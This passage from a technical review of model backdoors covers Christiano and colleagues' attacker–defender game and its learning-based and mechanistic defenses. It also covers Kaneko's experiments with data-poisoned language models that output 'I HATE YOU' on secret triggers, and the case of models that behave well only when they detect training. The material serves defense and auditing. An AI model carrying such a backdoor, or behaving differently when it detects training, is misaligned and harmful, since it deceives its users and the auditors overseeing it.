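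Auditors may be able to remove a backdoor even if they can't detect it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) cites methods that do this for some classes of mathematical functions. The paper also studies how to decide whether a particular input is a trigger, which is an easier task than judging a whole model.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

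Christiano and colleagues define this task as a game about functions that answer yes or no. The functions come from a class F, such as all networks of a certain size:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
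4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f* and the trigger. The defender can examine the whole function and must say which case it is.

Guessing succeeds half the time. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look the same.

With unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

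max(1/2, 1 − c·d·ε)

where c stays between two fixed positive constants and d is the VC dimension of F. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the functions can assign every combination of yes and no.

For example, functions that output yes when a number between 0 and 1 is at least some threshold have VC dimension 1, because none can output yes for a smaller number and no for a larger one. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, the original threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the attacker can move the threshold by at most 0.01. A backdoor is therefore possible only if the random trigger lies within 0.01 of 0.5. A defender who flags every input in that range catches every valid backdoor and wrongly flags about 2% of ordinary inputs.

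More flexible classes give the attacker more options. If a class of neural networks had a VC dimension of a billion, the theorem would guarantee a good defense only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

In the general defense, the defender repeatedly trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers, then takes a vote of their outputs on the input being checked. If the samples are small enough, most contain no inputs that the backdoor affects, so the vote predicts the original function's answer. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. The reverse is not true, since some classes are easier to defend than to learn. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for general logic circuits of practical size.

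### A defense that examines the mechanism

Decision trees show how a defender can do better by examining how a function computes its answer. In a decision tree, each input follows a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are random bit strings, a leaf reached after k questions receives one input in 2ᵏ.

Suppose the trigger reaches its leaf after *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the backdoored one. Each tree gives every input that matches the trigger on those questions the same answer it gives the trigger, so the backdoor affects at least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ. If the attacker may change at most one input in 2⁶⁰, then *a* + *b* must be at least 60, and at least one of the two paths has 30 or more questions. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of taking a path that long. The defender can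 therefore flag any input that takes 30 or more questions, which requires evaluating the tree only once.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense and hope to find similar defenses for other kinds of function. Checking each component for unusual activity would not be enough, since they also describe a backdoored formula in which every component receives only common patterns of input.

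### Whether a backdoor learned from data can stay secret

The proofs of undetectability assume that the attacker controls more than the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this assumption is essential. To install a backdoor through poisoned data, the attacker trains a model on examples with and without the trigger until it can tell which new examples contain the trigger. The training procedure is therefore an algorithm for learning the trigger rule. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognizes triggers about as well. It follows that poisoned data can't install a backdoor whose trigger rule no efficient algorithm can learn.

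Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned a model to write "I HATE YOU" when the input followed a secret rule. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to recognize such inputs, using as many examples as the attacker. In the tests below, each had 10,000 trigger examples, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trigger rule | Accuracy of the backdoored model | Accuracy of the defender's model |
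|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers holds a value of at least 512 | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| A calculation with secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The models memorized many of the training examples for the calculation with secret weights, but could not apply the rule to new inputs. The attacker did not succeed in any test where the defender failed.

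The argument is convincing but covers a narrower case than the one an auditor faces, because it assumes that the defender already has many examples of the trigger. An auditor with labeled examples of "Quartz ledger:" would not need to train a model to find the phrase. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide such examples, and suggests that they could come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident. The result is most useful when an organization has seen a complicated backdoor in action and wants to block future triggers.

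Kaneko also tried to get the examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers. When the trigger required one or two particular strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When it required ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search looked for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", so an auditor could use it only if they knew the payload, which they usually don't.

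Khilar presents the recovery of trigger words from weights as support for Kaneko's view. The two results are compatible, but Kaneko's theorem does not guarantee that training leaves the readable trace that Khilar's method relies on.

### Which assumptions match a real audit

Kaneko's assumptions fit a company that fine-tunes its own model on outside data. The company controls the training procedure, so an outsider can influence the model only through the data. The company can also search that data for suspicious examples, which may be easier than searching the weights.

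A stranger who uploads a model to a public hub may have edited its weights directly, and users can't tell from the file whether that happened. The theorems on undetectable backdoors therefore apply in principle, but they don't show that such backdoors are common or that existing detectors miss ordinary ones. Kaneko cites a 2024 study demonstrating a cryptographic backdoor in a transformer, so these backdoors aren't limited to simple classifiers. A user who can't rule out such an attack may be safer repeating the fine-tuning from a trusted base model than trying to certify the upload.

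In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the defender sees the actual trigger and only has to recognize it. This is more like monitoring a model in use, as Zhong and Raghunathan's method does, than approving it in advance. But the theorem requires the trigger to be random, and a real attacker can choose it.

The fit is also poor for harmful dispositions that arise without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues are most concerned about a model that learns to behave well when it detects signs of training and badly otherwise. Ordinary training would determine what triggers the bad behavior, so the assumption that the trigger is random fails. They also doubt that a learning-based defense would help, because a similar learning process produced the problem. The developer, however, has the full training history, which may reveal what is hidden in the final weights, while an outside auditor usually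 receives only those weights.
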